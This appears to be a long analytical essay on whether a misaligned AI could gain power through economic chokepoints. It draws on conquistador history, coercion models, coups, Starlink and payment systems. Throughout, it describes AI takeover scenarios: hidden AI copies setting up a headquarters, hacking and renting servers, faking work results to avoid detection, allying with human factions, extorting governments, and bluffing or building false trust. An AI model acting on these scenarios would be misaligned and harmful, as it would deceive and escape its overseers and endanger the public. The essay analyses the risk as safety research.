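Smallpox is the usual alternative explanation for Cortés's victory. After Barnett and others raised it, Kokotajlo added the caveat that small forces can win such victories "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Before reading one of them, a nineteenth-century account of about 1,400 pages, he recorded his predictions in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He concluded that without disease, Cortés would still have had more than a 10% chance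 of winning, and possibly more than 50%. Cortés had controlled the emperor before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed his Tlaxcalan allies as well as Aztecs.

Kokotajlo followed the good practice of writing his predictions down first, but he also judged whether they had come true, and one commenter warned him that a history that old was a poor guide. A 10% chance would be enough for his purpose, because he only needs to show that such conquests are possible. Disease may have mattered more for keeping Mexico than for winning it, because it killed many people who might later have driven the Spaniards out. Kokotajlo looked for evidence of this in the book and recalled none, but said he might have missed it.

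### Albuquerque's ports

Kokotajlo's third example avoids the problem of disease and is the only one of the three that involves literal chokepoints. From 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan and lead a Portuguese campaign to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, which then carried most of the world's trade, and so control who could trade there. According to Kokotajlo, Albuquerque had carried out the plan by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents belonged to far richer and more populous states, and in several battles they had more cannons.

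Malacca, on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, shows how this could work. Albuquerque arrived in July 1511 with 16 ships and 1,600 men, according to *Weapons, Forts and Military Strategies in East Asia* (2008), and took the city in August. He took advantage of political unrest under an unpopular sultan, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The Portuguese also had local help in many of their campaigns. Even a very large Portuguese expedition had only 2,000 or 3,000 Portuguese and mixed-race soldiers, usually with at least as many local auxiliaries, according to the website Weapons and Warfare.

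Much of the Portuguese success came from fast ships with heavy guns, which gave them an advantage at sea that they did not have on land. According to Resenha Crítica's review of *The First World Empire*, whatever military advantage they had in western India did not let them control large territories. They could interfere with merchants who needed to pass a port or a strait, but they had no comparable hold over a ruler whose wealth came from farmland hundreds of miles away. They also achieved little in China or Japan.

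Albuquerque's campaign is good evidence that a small force can capture chokepoints and profit from them. But the great Asian states went on governing themselves, so the campaign gives little support to the idea that chokepoints are enough for a takeover. The captured ports could also be lost. In 1640 the Dutch besieged Malacca with about 1,500 men and, according to EBSCO's *Capture of Malacca*, the sultan of Johor sent them 1,500 more.

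### How far the conquests apply to AI

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo prefers to see a military takeover as a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades some people to obey, defeats a rival with their help, and uses the larger force against the next rival. Kokotajlo says he wanted to refute a simple model of conquest in which the winner must start out stronger than everyone else combined.

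The Spanish conquest of Mexico fits this description well, but it is limited as evidence because size still mattered. By 1521 the alliance against the Aztecs was about as large as the forces defending them. Cortés had built an alliance far larger than his own force and ended up in charge of it. An AI could try something similar by advising one human faction in a conflict with another. It might offer better military software or propaganda and make itself indispensable, until the faction in effect had to follow its advice.

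The invaders had a large economy behind them, which complicates the comparison with AI. Cortés's steel, guns and horses came from Europe, and he could impress people by claiming to represent a powerful king. Later landings increased the number of Spaniards in Mexico perhaps eightfold, according to HistoryNet. Kokotajlo replies that Spain did not really fight the war. The governor of Cuba even sent a force to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited the survivors. Cortés is therefore a good example of an adventurer with few resources of his own, but he still depended on an advanced economy. An AI would similarly depend on chips and electricity that people supply.

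The comparison may be weakest where it relies on the victims' ignorance. Francisco Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor with 168 soldiers, had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat. People build and test AI systems, have argued for decades about whether they might rebel, and can use other AI systems for defense. But knowing about a danger helps only if people act on it. The Tlaxcalans knew the Spaniards were dangerous, yet allied with them because the Aztecs seemed worse. A country losing a war might likewise ally with an AI it knows is dangerous.

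Kokotajlo denies that he picked only successful cases. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that a third example would exist, and found Albuquerque in about 20 minutes. This third case supports his claim that such victories were not unique, but it doesn't show how often attempts failed. When someone asked him about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved.

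### Karnofsky's army of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines systems that can do whatever a skilled remote worker can. He sets aside why they might rebel and asks only whether they could win if they worked together against humanity.

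The threat comes from the number of AI copies that could run at once, because training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ basic calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The hardware needed for training could then supply 10¹⁶ seconds of work, enough for its owner to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

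The result depends on two uncertain assumptions. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation, there would be 3 million copies rather than 300 million. That would still be enough for an enormous research institute, but the copies would not rival humanity in number.

People could shut down the data centers if they noticed a revolt, so Karnofsky thinks the AI systems would first need a "headquarters", somewhere they could run safely. They might use payment, persuasion or threats to get people to rent servers for them. They might also stay on a company's servers and fake the results of the work they were supposed to be doing. From a headquarters, they could recruit more people, develop weapons and break into other computers. Governments might hesitate to attack a headquarters that could do enough damage, as they hesitate to attack some small countries today.

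Much of Karnofsky's argument fits the output-first view. He expects companies to use AI throughout the economy, and he thinks the copies could build a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. Their advantage would come from size, which they could reach much faster than a human population could. But he also describes a case in which people run very few human-level systems and leave most of the world's computers for other uses. A single AI could then hack into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few helpers and rent more machines, perhaps disguised as an investment firm. He considers this situation more dangerous in many ways, because the AI would have little competition for the spare computing power.

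That second case is the one that supports the chokepoint view, because computing power is the critical resource and AI's share of output starts near zero. The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 makes the first step in that case, getting onto outside computers, easier to believe. The later steps require the AI to hide a growing operation from banks, landlords and other AI systems, and Karnofsky says little about how often it would get caught. He expects some warning signs, but compares them to those before a revolution, when people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly.

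### The dispute since 2025

Forecasts of rapid AI progress have made the argument about delays more important. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*. According to Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the scenario predicts superhuman AI by 2027 and either utopia or human extinction by 2030. If the whole transition takes three years, a two-year delay in building factories could decide whether the economy grows first or AI gains power first.

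In a 2025 online exchange, a critic told two writers on AI's economic effects that they put too much weight on slow forces. Setting misaligned AI aside, the critic thought people were much more likely to lose control through an AI-enabled coup, propaganda or lobbying than by losing their economic role. One of the writers replied that coups and lobbying become much easier once governments no longer need people's work. Economic pressures can also build up for years and then change institutions suddenly in a crisis, as they did during the world wars.

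Soldiers can stop a coup today by refusing orders, and they would lose that power if machines replaced them. But the people staging a coup need to replace or win over only those who could stop it, which excludes most workers.

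## Why a small share of output can carry large leverage

A few industries matter much more than their share of output would suggest, just as the few people who could stop a coup matter more than their number. A country could do without some industries for a month with little disruption, while losing others would stop almost everything. Economists long treated an industry's sales as a good measure of how much its troubles would affect everyone else. Sales work as a measure for small losses but can be badly wrong for large ones.

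### Small losses

Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved the result behind this practice. He wanted to trace a country's productivity growth to the industries it came from. If markets are competitive, he showed, each industry's change in productivity counts in proportion to its sales divided by GDP. Economists call this Hulten's theorem and apply it to losses as well as gains:

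% change in total output = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in the industry's productivity

Suppose a country produces $1 trillion a year and one industry has sales of $40 billion, equal to 4% of GDP. If that industry produces 1% less with the same workers, machines and materials, the country loses 0.04% of its output, or $400 million, whether the industry's customers are hospitals or casinos.

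Sales here include sales to other firms. A power company that buys $60 million of fuel and sells $100 million of electricity adds $40 million to GDP, but Hulten's formula uses the full $100 million. The sales of all industries therefore add up to more than GDP, and an industry's sales share is usually larger than its share of output.

The theorem holds because buyers in a competitive market keep buying until the last unit is worth only what it costs them. A small cut in supply takes away those last units, so buyers lose about what they would have paid for them. Moving workers between industries would not help much, because they already work where they produce the most.

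Real markets are not fully competitive. In an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021), the economist David Baqaee explains that the theorem can fail even for small shocks when firms charge more than their costs, because spending on an input no longer measures what it contributes. Free software is a more extreme case, because a code library that nobody pays for has no sales, though thousands of companies may be unable to operate without it.

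### Large losses

A large cut in supply also takes away units that are worth far more to users than their price. A household that loses a little electricity might stop heating its swimming pool. If it loses nearly all of its electricity, it also loses its refrigerator, its lights and perhaps its water supply.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend Hulten's theorem to cover such losses. They compare Walmart with the whole US electricity industry. Each has sales of about 4% of US GDP, so under Hulten's theorem equal shocks to them should do equal damage. But if Walmart's stores closed, most customers could shop somewhere else, whereas very few electricity users could replace their supply if the power industry shut down.

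Electricity and Walmart differ in how their sales shares change during a shortage. Hulten's theorem still applies to each small step of a large loss, but with the share at that step. If electricity becomes scarce, its price soars and people spend more of their income on it, so its share rises and each further cut hurts more than the last. Walmart's share falls if it runs into trouble, because its customers leave, so each further cut hurts less.

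How much the share changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When an input's relative price rises by 1%, users cut their relative use of it by about 5% if the elasticity is 5, but by only about 0.2% if it is 0.2. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the share stays constant and the theorem remains accurate even for large shocks.

Baqaee and Farhi applied their method to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Hulten's theorem alone implies that the shocks reduced world output by 0.23%. Allowing for the change in oil's sales share raises the estimated loss to 0.61%. That is good evidence that oil's sales share understates its importance, but the loss is still far from a collapse. Most of the world's oil kept flowing in the 1970s, so the episode can't show directly what a nearly complete cut would do.

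In a simulated 88-industry model of the US economy, a large negative shock to oil and gas reduced total output more than the same shock to any other industry, including retail trade, which has roughly the same sales. Nearly every producer uses oil and gas directly or indirectly, so consumers can't avoid a shortage by buying different products.

According to the same research, it matters whether a shock hits a firm or an industry, because firms within an industry can often replace one another, while different industries' products are usually poor substitutes. An attack that disables one of 50 similar suppliers is closer to the Walmart case. But if all 50 run the same vulnerable software, one attack could disable the whole industry, leaving no rival to take over.

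### A worked illustration

Suppose one input accounts for 4% of spending and everything else for 96%. Nobody can move workers or machines between the two, and x is the fraction of the input's normal supply that remains. With an elasticity of substitution e, the simplest version of Baqaee and Farhi's model gives

output = [0.04 × x^((e − 1)/e) + 0.96]^(e/(e − 1))

where normal output is 1. If e is 0.2, this becomes (0.04 × x⁻⁴ + 0.96)^(−1/4). An 80% cut leaves x = 0.2, so x⁻⁴ is 625, the bracket is 25.96, and output is about 0.44. The economy has lost about 56% of its output.

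| Elasticity | Output lost if supply falls 5% | Output lost if supply falls 50% | Output lost if supply falls 80% | Input's share of spending after the 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 11% | 56% | 96% |

All four inputs look equally important both before the shock and after a 5% cut, so ordinary fluctuations would not reveal which one the economy depends on. After an 80% cut, the most harmful shortage does about 15 times as much damage as the least harmful one.

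An elasticity of substitution of 0.2 is low but plausible over a short period. In their main simulation, Baqaee and Farhi use elasticities of 0.9 between the types of goods that consumers buy, 0.5 between labor and purchased inputs, and 0.001 between inputs from different industries. They chose these values to fit earlier estimates.

The 56% figure still depends on strong assumptions, including that nobody can change jobs. If productivity in the industry fell by 80% but workers could move into it freely, the same model would give a loss of about 12%. Baqaee and Farhi think it is more realistic in the short run to assume that workers can't move, since they need time to find and learn new jobs. Extra workers would also be little help if the problem were a control system that nobody could unlock.

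The illustration also uses one elasticity for every level of shortage. In a real emergency, governments would ration the input and give it to hospitals and food producers first, and engineers would find crude replacements. But a sudden cut could also break equipment and bankrupt firms, and the formula does not include those losses. The direction of the result is much more reliable than the exact number.

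### Why a vital input can become a smaller part of the economy

An input's share of output can also fall because the input becomes cheap and plentiful. With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the supply of the input in the illustration would raise total output by only 1%, but the input's price would fall so far that its share of spending would drop from 4% to about 0.3%. Removing 90% of the larger supply would again cut total output by about 56%.

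Baqaee and Farhi describe a similar process in the US, where industries with slow productivity growth took up a growing share of sales. They calculate that this shift reduced total productivity growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014.

AI services could follow this pattern if they mostly complement human work. Suppose an AI system schedules a hospital's operations, orders its drugs and manages its records for $1,000 a month. If competition cuts the price to $10, the system's contribution to measured output almost disappears, though the hospital depends on it as much as before. The hospital may depend on it even more if the staff who remember the old procedures have retired.

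If AI replaces people who do the same work, its share should rise instead, because customers would move their spending from human labor to AI. In the simple case of perfect substitution, AI's share grew from 1% to half of output in four years. Both processes could happen at once in different parts of the economy, so AI's total share would be a poor measure of how badly people would cope without it.

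### From damage to leverage

Damage gives someone leverage only if it comes with a threat and a demand. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models such threats between countries. A powerful country, or hegemon, controls an input that foreign firms use and tells each firm to meet its demands or lose access. The demands can include money, limits on trade with a rival, and political concessions.

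The firm then has two options. If it complies, it keeps the input but bears the cost of the demand, which Clayton and colleagues call the inside option. If it refuses, it avoids that cost but has to manage without the input, which they call the outside option. It complies only if

V − T ≥ V°

where V is the value of the business with access, T is the cost of the demand, and V° is the value of the business without access. This is the participation constraint. For example, a foreign bank might be worth $100 million with access to the hegemon's payment system and $70 million without it. The bank would accept a demand that costs it $20 million and refuse one that costs $40 million. The most the hegemon can demand is $30 million.

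In the model, a hegemon therefore gains power both by making its own service better and by making the alternatives worse. It encourages foreign firms to use its payment system, which becomes more useful as more firms join, and discourages them from using their own country's system, which then stays small and inefficient. Much of this integration is good for business, but it also makes a later threat more effective.

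Foreign governments in the model anticipate the hegemon's demands and act first, subsidizing local alternatives and restricting the use of the hegemon's system. In the simplest version, they expect the hegemon to take all the gains from using its system, so they cut themselves off completely and the hegemon is left with no power. The hegemon can do better by credibly promising to limit its demands, for instance by accepting international rules, so that other countries keep using its system.

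An attacker can also combine several threats. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) shows that a hegemon gains the most power by threatening to end as many relationships as it can at once. A bank that could survive losing either foreign software or foreign loans might not survive losing both.

### Measuring power

To compare threats, Clayton and colleagues define a hegemon's power over a country as log V − log V°, the proportional loss of profits if the country's firms lose access. For the bank above, this is log(100/70), or about 0.36. They then show how to estimate power from data on spending. In the version they use for their main estimates, it is

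Power = β/(1 − β) × the sum over sectors of { s × 1/(1 − h) × log[1 − f + f × (1 − c)^((h − 1)/(k − 1))] }

with simplified letters for their symbols:

- s is the sector's share of the country's spending on inputs.
- f is the share of the sector's inputs that comes from abroad.
- c is the share of those foreign inputs that the hegemon controls.
- h is the elasticity of substitution between domestic and foreign inputs.
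- k is the elasticity of substitution between inputs from different foreign countries.
- β measures returns to scale, and Clayton and colleagues set it at 0.8.

They use two sectors, finance and everything else. They set k at 1.78 for finance, meaning one country's services are a poor replacement for another's, and at 6 for everything else. In both sectors h is half of k, because domestic products are usually worse replacements for foreign ones than other foreign products are.

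By one estimate, finance is an important source of American power over other countries, even though most countries spend little on it. Almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing.

### Why 95% control is much more than 85%

A hegemon that controls 95% of the foreign supply leaves 5% to others. If it controls 85%, it leaves 15%, which is three times as much. As an illustration, suppose a country spends 5% of its input budget on finance and buys a fifth of that abroad. With the values that Clayton and colleagues use for finance, the formula gives these losses when the hegemon cuts the country off:

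| Share of foreign finance the hegemon controls | Rise in the effective cost of foreign finance | Loss of profits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 4% |
| 75% | 6 times | 7% |
| 85% | 11 times | 10% |
| 95% | 47 times | 17% |
| 99% | about 370 times | 26% |

The middle column, (1/(1 − c))^(1/(k − 1)), measures how much more the country would have to pay to get the same benefit from the remaining foreign suppliers. Going from 75% to 85% control adds 3 percentage points to the loss of profits, and going from 85% to 95% adds more than 6. For goods that are easier to replace (k = 6), the effective cost would rise by only 46% at 85% control and 82% at 95%.

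In a less technical article, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) write that at 85% control "the hegemon's leverage dissipates rapidly". This slightly overstates the effect for the country in the table, which would still lose 10% of its profits. But the country has cut the hegemon's power by more than a third while moving only a tenth of its foreign spending on finance.

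The losses are also smaller than they look, because they are losses of profits, not national income. With β at 0.8, profits are about a fifth of national income, so even the loss at 95% control would be only about 3% of national income. A government might change its trade policy to avoid that loss, but it would hardly give up its independence.

Clayton and colleagues make two assumptions that keep these figures low. They study the medium run, when firms have had time to rearrange their purchases but not to build a new financial system, so losses in the first days could be much worse. They also assume that each target is small enough for the remaining suppliers to serve it without raising their prices.

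That second assumption would fail if an AI threatened every country at once. A small alternative supplier that can protect one country well would be nearly useless to all of them together, because the remaining suppliers would have to serve the whole world with 15% or 5% of the normal supply. In the earlier illustration, with a 4% input and an elasticity of 0.2, the world would lose about 67% of its output if 15% of the supply remained and 89% if 5% remained.

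### Most inputs are not chokepoints

These calculations do not imply that small industries generally have power. The same 80% cut to a 4% input reduces output by only 4% if the elasticity is 5. Clayton and colleagues conclude that most threats are weak because the threatening country controls too little of the supply or its target can find good substitutes.

Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets out three conditions a chokepoint must meet for a country to use it as a weapon. One country or a group of close allies must control nearly all of the market, substitutes must be unavailable in the short term, and the controlling side must be able to hurt its target much more than itself.

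American tariffs usually provide little leverage because the United States does not control the market for other countries' exports. It is the world's largest importer, but it buys only about 13% of all imports, so a country that lost the American market could still sell to the rest of the world. Fishman notes that US tariffs sharply reduced Brazil's and China's exports to the United States in 2025, yet both countries set records for total exports.

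Medical masks show that a large market share does not guarantee lasting leverage. In early 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China, and American producers supplied less than 10% of demand. When China restricted exports, stores ran out. But masks are simple to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks. A threat to withhold masks would have had some force in March 2020 and very little a year later.

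Leverage also depends on how much using it would hurt the side that holds it, as US tariffs on Canada show. Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and can't quickly redirect its pipelines. But American refineries and power grids also need Canadian energy, and one economist estimated that a 25% tariff would cost American households about $700 each. The US government exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff it collected on Canadian goods was 3.1%.

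Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, meet all three conditions much better. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, and a new mine typically takes nine years to start production. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and rare-earth magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30% of the American supply of neodymium, one of these metals, would reduce US GDP by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion.

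That estimate is very high compared with Baqaee and Farhi's 0.61% of world output for the oil shocks. It is plausible only if manufacturers could do very little to use less neodymium or redesign their products. Even a loss a tenth as large would be more than 15 times China's yearly export earnings from the whole group of metals.

An AI that took over a system would likewise need to control the backups, keep engineers from restoring service, and survive the disruption. Surviving would be particularly hard for an AI that runs on the electricity it threatens to cut off.

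### What a threat cannot win

The participation constraint also limits what a successful threat can achieve. A target will give up no more than it would lose by refusing. If a cut-off would cost a country $1 trillion a year and engineers would need three years to build a replacement, the country would lose $3 trillion by refusing. It might pay $500 billion once to avoid that. But if the attacker demanded $500 billion every year forever, the payments would exceed $3 trillion after the sixth year, leaving aside interest, so the country would do better to refuse and build the replacement.

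Permanent rule by an AI would be far worse for people than almost any temporary loss. A threat strong enough to win money, computing power or a delay in new regulations may therefore be much too weak to make a government surrender permanently. Evidence that small groups can extort concessions does not show that they can take over, which is an important gap in the chokepoint view.

An attacker might get around the limit by asking for concessions that make its next threat stronger. Suppose a government refuses to give up control of its country but agrees to close a backup network, which seems minor. Refusing the next demand would then leave the government worse off than before, so the attacker can demand more. The hegemon in Clayton and colleagues' model similarly weakens the alternatives when it discourages firms from using their own country's payment system. A government that understood this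 pattern would consider what the first demand might lead to, and would have good reason to refuse it.

Dealing with people separately is another way around the limit. Suppose 1,000 banks share a backup payment system. An attacker tells each bank to leave the backup, at a cost of $1 million, or lose access to the main system, at a cost of $5 million. Every bank leaves, and the backup closes. If the backup was worth $20 billion to the country, the country has given up far more than the $5 billion it would have lost if all the banks had refused. Clayton and colleagues make the general point that each target considers only its own costs, while the hegemon gains from the combined effect of every target's choice.

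So the limit is strongest when people recognize the threat and respond together. It is weaker when companies, agencies and countries make separate deals, especially if they don't know what the others have agreed to.

### Where the comparison with states may fail

Clayton and colleagues assume that targets know what the hegemon controls and what it can do. A misaligned AI might gain access to important systems secretly. Governments in the model build alternatives in advance, but governments unaware of the AI's access would have no reason to, so the AI could keep leverage that a known rival would have lost. But it could not use a secret threat to bargain. Once it made a demand, people would start looking for ways to remove it, and they might doubt it could carry out its threat. An AI could also bluff, and frightened officials might concede more than the real danger justified.

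A deal also requires some confidence that the other side will keep it. A hegemon usually wants to continue trading, and it has a record that others can check. People might not know what a misaligned AI wanted or whether it would restore a system after they complied. If they expected it to break its promise, even a devastating threat would give them little reason to obey. The AI could try to build trust by making small demands first and keeping its promises.

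The targets in the model can only comply or do without the input, and cannot attack the hegemon or seize what it controls. People facing an AI, however, might be able to cut its power, erase its copies or retake the system by force. If they could do this quickly, they would lose much less by refusing than the spending data suggest.

The measure of power also includes only profits. A long failure of water or hospital systems would kill people, and to prevent those deaths a government might accept terms it would never accept to protect its GDP. It might also refuse them almost regardless of the harm it expected. In 1940 the British government rejected peace talks with Germany while expecting heavy bombing and possibly an invasion.

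The most serious difference is that an AI may not need anyone's agreement. The participation constraint limits what people will hand over in a bargain, but not what an AI could take through direct command of a system, for example by moving money, changing records or locking out the people who would organize a response. A state that did this to another state would normally have to fear retaliation against its territory and citizens, whereas an AI with copies in many countries might have less to lose.

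## What control of communications, payments, networks and weapons would give

An AI that controlled a system directly would not need to bargain over it, but what it could do would depend on the system. Control of a bank's computers, for example, would let it move money but not arrest anyone. Communications, payments, computer networks and weapons differ in size, in how few parties control them and in how quickly people could manage without them.

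They also differ in what people let AI do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguish an AI system's affordances (what it has the means to affect) from its permissions (what its operators authorize it to do). An AI that screens payments for fraud works inside a critical system, but it has little power there if it can only flag payments for someone to check. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen both affordances and permissions until advanced AI has enough access to cause a disaster if it malfunctions or is misaligned.

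### Communications: what coup plotters gain from a radio station

Telephone and internet companies have sales of roughly $1.5 trillion a year, a little over 1% of world output. Most countries have several mobile networks and many broadcasters, so control is less concentrated than it was when a capital had one radio station. Military coups from that period are the best evidence of what control of communications can do, because small groups of soldiers often took over whole countries and usually tried to seize the station early.

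In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the other officers do, because ending up on the losing side can mean prison or death. Other writers had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections among officers, who back the side they agree with. Singh built a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana who had taken part in coups there, some as rebels and some on the government's side. Most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice of side, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach's (2017) review of the book.

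A convincing broadcast could win officers over to a coup by persuading them that it will succeed. In a hypothetical case, an officer thinks that joining a coup that fails would be four times as bad as staying loyal when a coup succeeds. He does better to join if success is more than four times as likely as failure, which means a chance above 80%. If a broadcast raises his estimate from 60% to 85%, he changes sides, even though he thinks no worse of the government than before. His decision then makes the next officer more confident that the coup will succeed.

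Singh therefore advises plotters to spend little of the broadcast on their reasons. They should say that they have already won and that everyone important supports them, which may come true if enough soldiers believe it. Belief that a coup is failing can also help make it fail, as happened in Moscow in 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side spread the story that their troops were deserting. The plotters lost confidence that anyone would obey them and canceled the attack on parliament.

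Between 1950 and 2000, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia had at least one coup attempt, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. In the 1970s there were about a dozen attempts a year, and around half succeeded, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style*. That success rate is a poor measure of how easy governments are to overthrow, because plotters choose when to act. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that the rate stays near one half because it reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and notes that it is highest for those with the least firepower.

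The contribution of the radio station itself is harder to measure. Singh's statistics use proxies for coordination, such as the rank of the plotters. Coups by senior officers succeed more often, and he thinks this is because generals can more easily convince others that the matter is settled, but generals also command more troops. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that plotters may get access to the airwaves because they already have support, in which case the broadcast is partly a sign of success rather than a cause of it. In addition, seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

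Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is the best-known counterexample. Soldiers occupied the state broadcaster and made a newscaster read their statement, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country by video call on CNN Türk, which the soldiers had not yet shut down. Crowds then surrounded the soldiers' tanks. Singh said in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that the statement lacked credibility because it was anonymous and a newscaster read it. Orbach concludes more broadly that nobody can silence the other side in a modern country with so many channels.

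An AI might do better than the Turkish plotters at this. It could imitate a general's voice, answer thousands of worried officers at once, and perhaps block a president's call if it had access to enough networks. But in all of these coups the broadcast was aimed at armed people who could act on it, and the plotters had some troops from the start. An AI that controlled every television channel but had no soldiers on its side would have to get some to obey it. False orders might achieve this for a few hours, until officers met in person or reached someone they knew.

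So far, AI has much more influence over what people read and watch than over the channels that carry it. Algorithms choose most of what users see on the largest social networks, and hundreds of millions of people get information from chatbots. The companies that run these systems can still change them or turn them off.

### Communications: cutting an army off from Starlink

Satellite internet is much more concentrated than broadcasting. Starlink, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, has far wider coverage than any other service, though its sales of roughly $10 billion in 2025 were less than 0.01% of world output. Both armies in Ukraine came to rely on it. SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops used terminals that middlemen imported through other countries. By the end of 2025, the troops were attaching these terminals to attack drones.

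In February 2026, SpaceX agreed with Ukraine to disable every Starlink terminal in the country that was not on a Ukrainian register, according to Kolomychenko's *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military* (2026). Russian units lost drone video, found it harder to coordinate groups on the move, and fell back on radio and fiber-optic cables. Kolomychenko expected the loss to cause inconvenience and inefficiency but not a collapse of command.

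The military effect seems to have been substantial, though it is hard to measure. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, estimates that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40% less effective. The Insider, citing Ukraine's general staff, reports 338 combat engagements on February 1 and no more than 200 on any day from February 2 to 8. These counts are weak evidence because they compare a week with a single day that may have been unusual, and because OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, dates the cut-off to February 5, three days after the numbers fell.

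How long Russia needed to work around the loss of Starlink depends on what counts as a replacement. OSW reports that by February 9 a Ukrainian defense adviser had described mass deliveries of substitute terminals to Russian troops. Analysts in The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort* (2026) estimated that Russia would need about three months, possibly longer, to expand a technical solution. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung estimated that an adequate replacement would take three to five years.

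The slower estimate looks more accurate so far. Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet, but none of the 16 satellites it launched in July had reached the expected altitude by the end of August, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 31, 2026*. The newsletter article *New Russian Tech Aimed At Ukraine* reports that Rassvet covers Ukraine two or three times a day, for 60 to 90 minutes each time. Rassvet had 12 to 15 working satellites, while Starlink has about 10,000 satellites.

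So SpaceX, with a tiny share of world output, weakened one of the world's largest armies within days and kept it weaker for months. But SpaceX could only deny service. It could not tell Russian units where to go, and they went on fighting.

Ukraine may have had a similar experience in 2022, during its counterattack near Kherson. Reuters reported that Musk ordered his staff to cut Starlink coverage over parts of the country (Semafor, *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive*, 2025). SpaceX disputes this. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and Kherson (Euromaidan Press, *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*). If the report is right, Musk's decision changed the course of a battle but didn't stop Ukraine from winning the campaign.

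### Payments: who runs them and what AI does there

When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, clearing works out what each bank owes and settlement moves the money. Central banks usually run the systems that settle the largest payments. The US Federal Reserve's system, Fedwire, moves more than $4 trillion on a typical business day, so in about seven business days it moves a sum equal to a year of US GDP. The Fed charges banks only about half a billion dollars a year for all its payment services. Private organizations run other parts of the payment system, including the card networks and SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks.

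Control is therefore very concentrated within each currency and fairly concentrated worldwide. According to Clayton and colleagues, the United States and its allies supply 80 to 90% or more of financial services in many countries. Leverage rises steeply at such high shares. The United States has used this leverage, for example by pressing the bank HSBC to disclose transactions linked to the Chinese company Huawei.

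Denial of the payment system would stop banks from paying one another. Command would give less power than it seems to, because a bank balance is a record that other people agree to honor. Whoever could write to the ledgers could pay or ruin anyone, but others could reverse the changes. If a hostile AI moved $1 trillion into its own accounts, governments could declare the transfers void and restore an earlier copy of the records. This would be slow and would cause many disputes, but the transfers would not have destroyed any physical assets.

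Theft is more likely to succeed when it is small enough to go unnoticed. In 2016 criminals posing as Bangladesh's central bank ordered payments of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. About $100 million went out before staff at several banks noticed problems and stopped the rest. Roughly $80 million of that reached the Philippines, where most of it vanished. An AI could pay many human helpers with $80 million, but it could not run a country on that amount.

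The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over Britain's financial stability, reported little evidence in its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) that financial firms used advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance or trading. This was partly because firms thought the risks of using unpredictable systems outweighed the benefits. The committee expected such use to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on agentic AI, which acts without a person approving each step, in payments and financial markets. It worried that a firm might profit from such agents while other people suffered from more fraud or sharper market swings.

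Researchers have already tried AI in a job close to the center of the payment system. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, tested whether ChatGPT could manage a bank's cash during the day in a simulated system for large payments. The bank must keep enough money for urgent payments without delaying others too long. The agent made consistent choices across scenarios, but the paper still calls for human oversight and safeguards. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in financial market infrastructures*, by Cruz Lopez, describes AI in real payment and settlement systems that detects fraud, watches for faults and helps decide how much collateral traders must provide.

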